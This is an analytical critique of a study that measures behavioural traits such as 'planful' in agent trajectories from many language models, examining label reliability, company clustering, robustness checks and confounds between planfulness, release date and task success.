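To check GPT-OSS-120B's labels, one person labelled 56 of the same steps, taken from eight trajectories. The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.30 over all categories and 0.22 for planning. The published counts imply that the model marked planning in 22 steps, of which the person marked seven, and that the person marked it in four others.

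The categories themselves may cause some of the disagreement. They come from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which defines planning as deciding what to do next and reasoning as working with information already at hand. One sentence can easily involve both. Two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.87, but on 20 sentences from research papers rather than on agents' steps. Better agreement on trajectories is possible, since the judge model that Song and colleagues used, with detailed written rules for each label, reached 0.83 against the majority view of three people.

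The importance of low agreement depends on the kind of error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which push labels in no consistent direction, from systematic errors, which distort them predictably.

Suppose first that GPT-OSS-120B makes the same errors with every model. If the rates from the 56 steps are accurate, it applies the planning label to 64% of steps that contain planning and 33% of steps that don't. A model that plans in 20% of its steps would then get the label in 39% of them, and one that plans in 60% would get it in 52%. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 12, but the two models would still be ranked correctly. Thirty trajectories of average length contain about 1,000 steps, enough to detect a 12-point gap.

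The errors could also depend on how a model writes. GPT-OSS-120B might wrongly label half of the non-planning steps as planning for a model that begins many steps with "Let me", compared with 20% for a terser model. If both models actually plan in 20% of steps, GPT-OSS-120B would label 53% of the first model's steps as planning and 29% of the second's. More data would not remove this gap. The gap would appear in both halves of the data and in every task type, and it would distinguish the models, so it would pass all three filters.

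High accuracy does not prevent such errors. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug study with a true effect of 1.0. Labels that were wrong at random 15% of the time gave an estimate of 0.62. Two sets of labels that were about 94% accurate, but whose errors depended on which drug the patient had received, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

A useful check would be to have people label a few hundred steps from each of several models and compare GPT-OSS-120B's error rates across the models. Eight trajectories are far too few for this. The linguistic factors avoid labelling errors because a program counts the words, although what the counts mean about a model is still open to interpretation.

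### Does "planful" track companies?

Fifteen of the 18 OpenAI models score below average on the planful trait, while all nine models from Alibaba, all six from Moonshot and all five from Zhipu score above average. Company accounts for about 52% of the variance in the published scores. Grouping the 78 models at random into companies of the same sizes would account for about 13% on average. The split between OpenAI and all the other companies alone accounts for a third of the variance.

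This dependence reduces the effective sample size. Planful scores for models from the same company correlate at about 0.48. If scores on another measure are equally correlated within companies, the 78 models provide about as much information about the correlation between the two measures as 25 independent models would.

Hidden reasoning is one possible cause of OpenAI's low scores. Zhao and colleagues analysed all the text that an agent produced, including any recorded reasoning. But OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of developer documentation, says that its models' reasoning tokens are not visible through its API, so a model that plans in hidden text would appear not to plan. The same page says that GPT-5.5 can write visible text between periods of thinking, and GPT-5.5 scores 0.71, compared with −1.62 for GPT-5.2. Hidden reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 does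 not use it and still scores −1.10.

Company does not fully explain the planning scores. Anthropic's models range from −0.96 to 1.98, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are above average. To test whether planning is also a property of individual models, a researcher could repeat the shuffling test, swapping names only among models from the same company. If the real data were still more consistent than the shuffled data, company style could not explain the excess.

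Song and colleagues provide independent evidence that models from the same company differ. They gave 18 models the same 86 everyday tasks, three times each, with the same harness, tools and system prompt. A judge model scored each trajectory on 23 kinds of behaviour, such as when the agent asks the user questions. The researchers then built a profile of each model from a random 10% of the tasks and compared it with profiles built from the remaining tasks. The closest match was the same model 80% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, and a model from the same family 99% of the time.

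Nearly all the mistakes were therefore confusions between models in the same family. Models in a family resemble each other strongly, but most could still be told apart. Recognising a model doesn't require it to have a broad trait, because 23 unrelated habits would identify it just as well. Systematic errors by the judge could also make models easier to recognise.

### Leaving out one task type at a time

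Zhao and colleagues also removed each of the 12 task types in turn and repeated the entire analysis, including the filters. The two functional factors reappeared every time, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.97. The linguistic factors were less stable, as only six of the 12 repeats produced exactly four of them and the others produced three, five or six. Absolutist was the least stable, with a coefficient of 0.76 without science tasks, 0.61 without software engineering tasks, and no counterpart without dialogue tasks.

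No single task type therefore creates the planful and deliberate factors. But some of these tests barely changed the data. Removing the graphical tasks took away only 180 trajectories, and removing one of the six task types that draw on Terminal-Bench left the other five in place. Leaving out the whole benchmark, or one company at a time, would be a harder test. The planful factor would probably still appear in both cases, because its features count the same label.

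A few models account for much of the variance in two of the linguistic factors. Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS-20B account for 48% of the variance in the "absolutist" factor. GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet account for 37% of the variance in the "responsible" factor.

The score table also lists Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a date in its name and once without, which looks like an accidental retest. If both entries are the same model, their scores should be close. On five factors they differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, less than the roughly 1.1 that typically separates two randomly chosen models. On the absolutist factor they score −0.66 and 2.38, a gap of about three standard deviations. One pair is weak evidence, but it fits the other signs that the absolutist factor is unreliable.

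### Success, release date and self-description

Newer models are more planful, and more planful models succeed more often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly aids success, but newer models are also more capable, which could produce both correlations. If success and release date correlated at 0.5, the correlation between planfulness and success would fall from 0.38 to about 0.22 after controlling for release date, just short of significance. With an effective sample size of 25 models, even the original 0.38 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.67.

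The success rates are also hard to interpret because the researchers balanced successful and failed runs where they could, which pulls each model's rate towards 50%. A direct test would be to give one model the same tasks with and without an instruction to state a plan at each step.

The factors hardly correlated with models' self-reports on a standard personality questionnaire. The correlation between the Planful factor and self-reported conscientiousness was 0.12. The published P value implies a sample of about 65 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.35 if the models are independent. This interval excludes a strong correlation but includes 0.30, which is typical of people.

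### Why habits are easier to establish than goals

The study's best-supported claims are that models differ in how often they write "we" or state what they will do next, and that these differences partly carry over from one type of task to another. The evidence on writing style doesn't depend on GPT-OSS-120B's labels, but the evidence on planning does, and nobody has yet shown that the labels are equally accurate for every model.

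Such habits are easy to study because every trajectory provides evidence of them. An agent that books a flight and one that repairs a program both produce sentences, so researchers can compare them on the same scale using existing records. This is why the study could cover ten times as many models as the blocks study. Measuring goal-directedness, by contrast, requires tasks with a known goal, an estimate of what the model could have achieved, and a way to tell lack of effort from lack of skill.

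The claim about habits also stays closer to the data. A high planful score means that a model often states plans, whether or not it carries them out. GPT-5.1 has the lowest score, partly because it may plan once at the start and then run long batches of commands, which could be an efficient way to pursue a goal. In the blocks task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, and then did not. A count of stated plans could count that statement as planning, even though the model failed to pursue its goal at that point.
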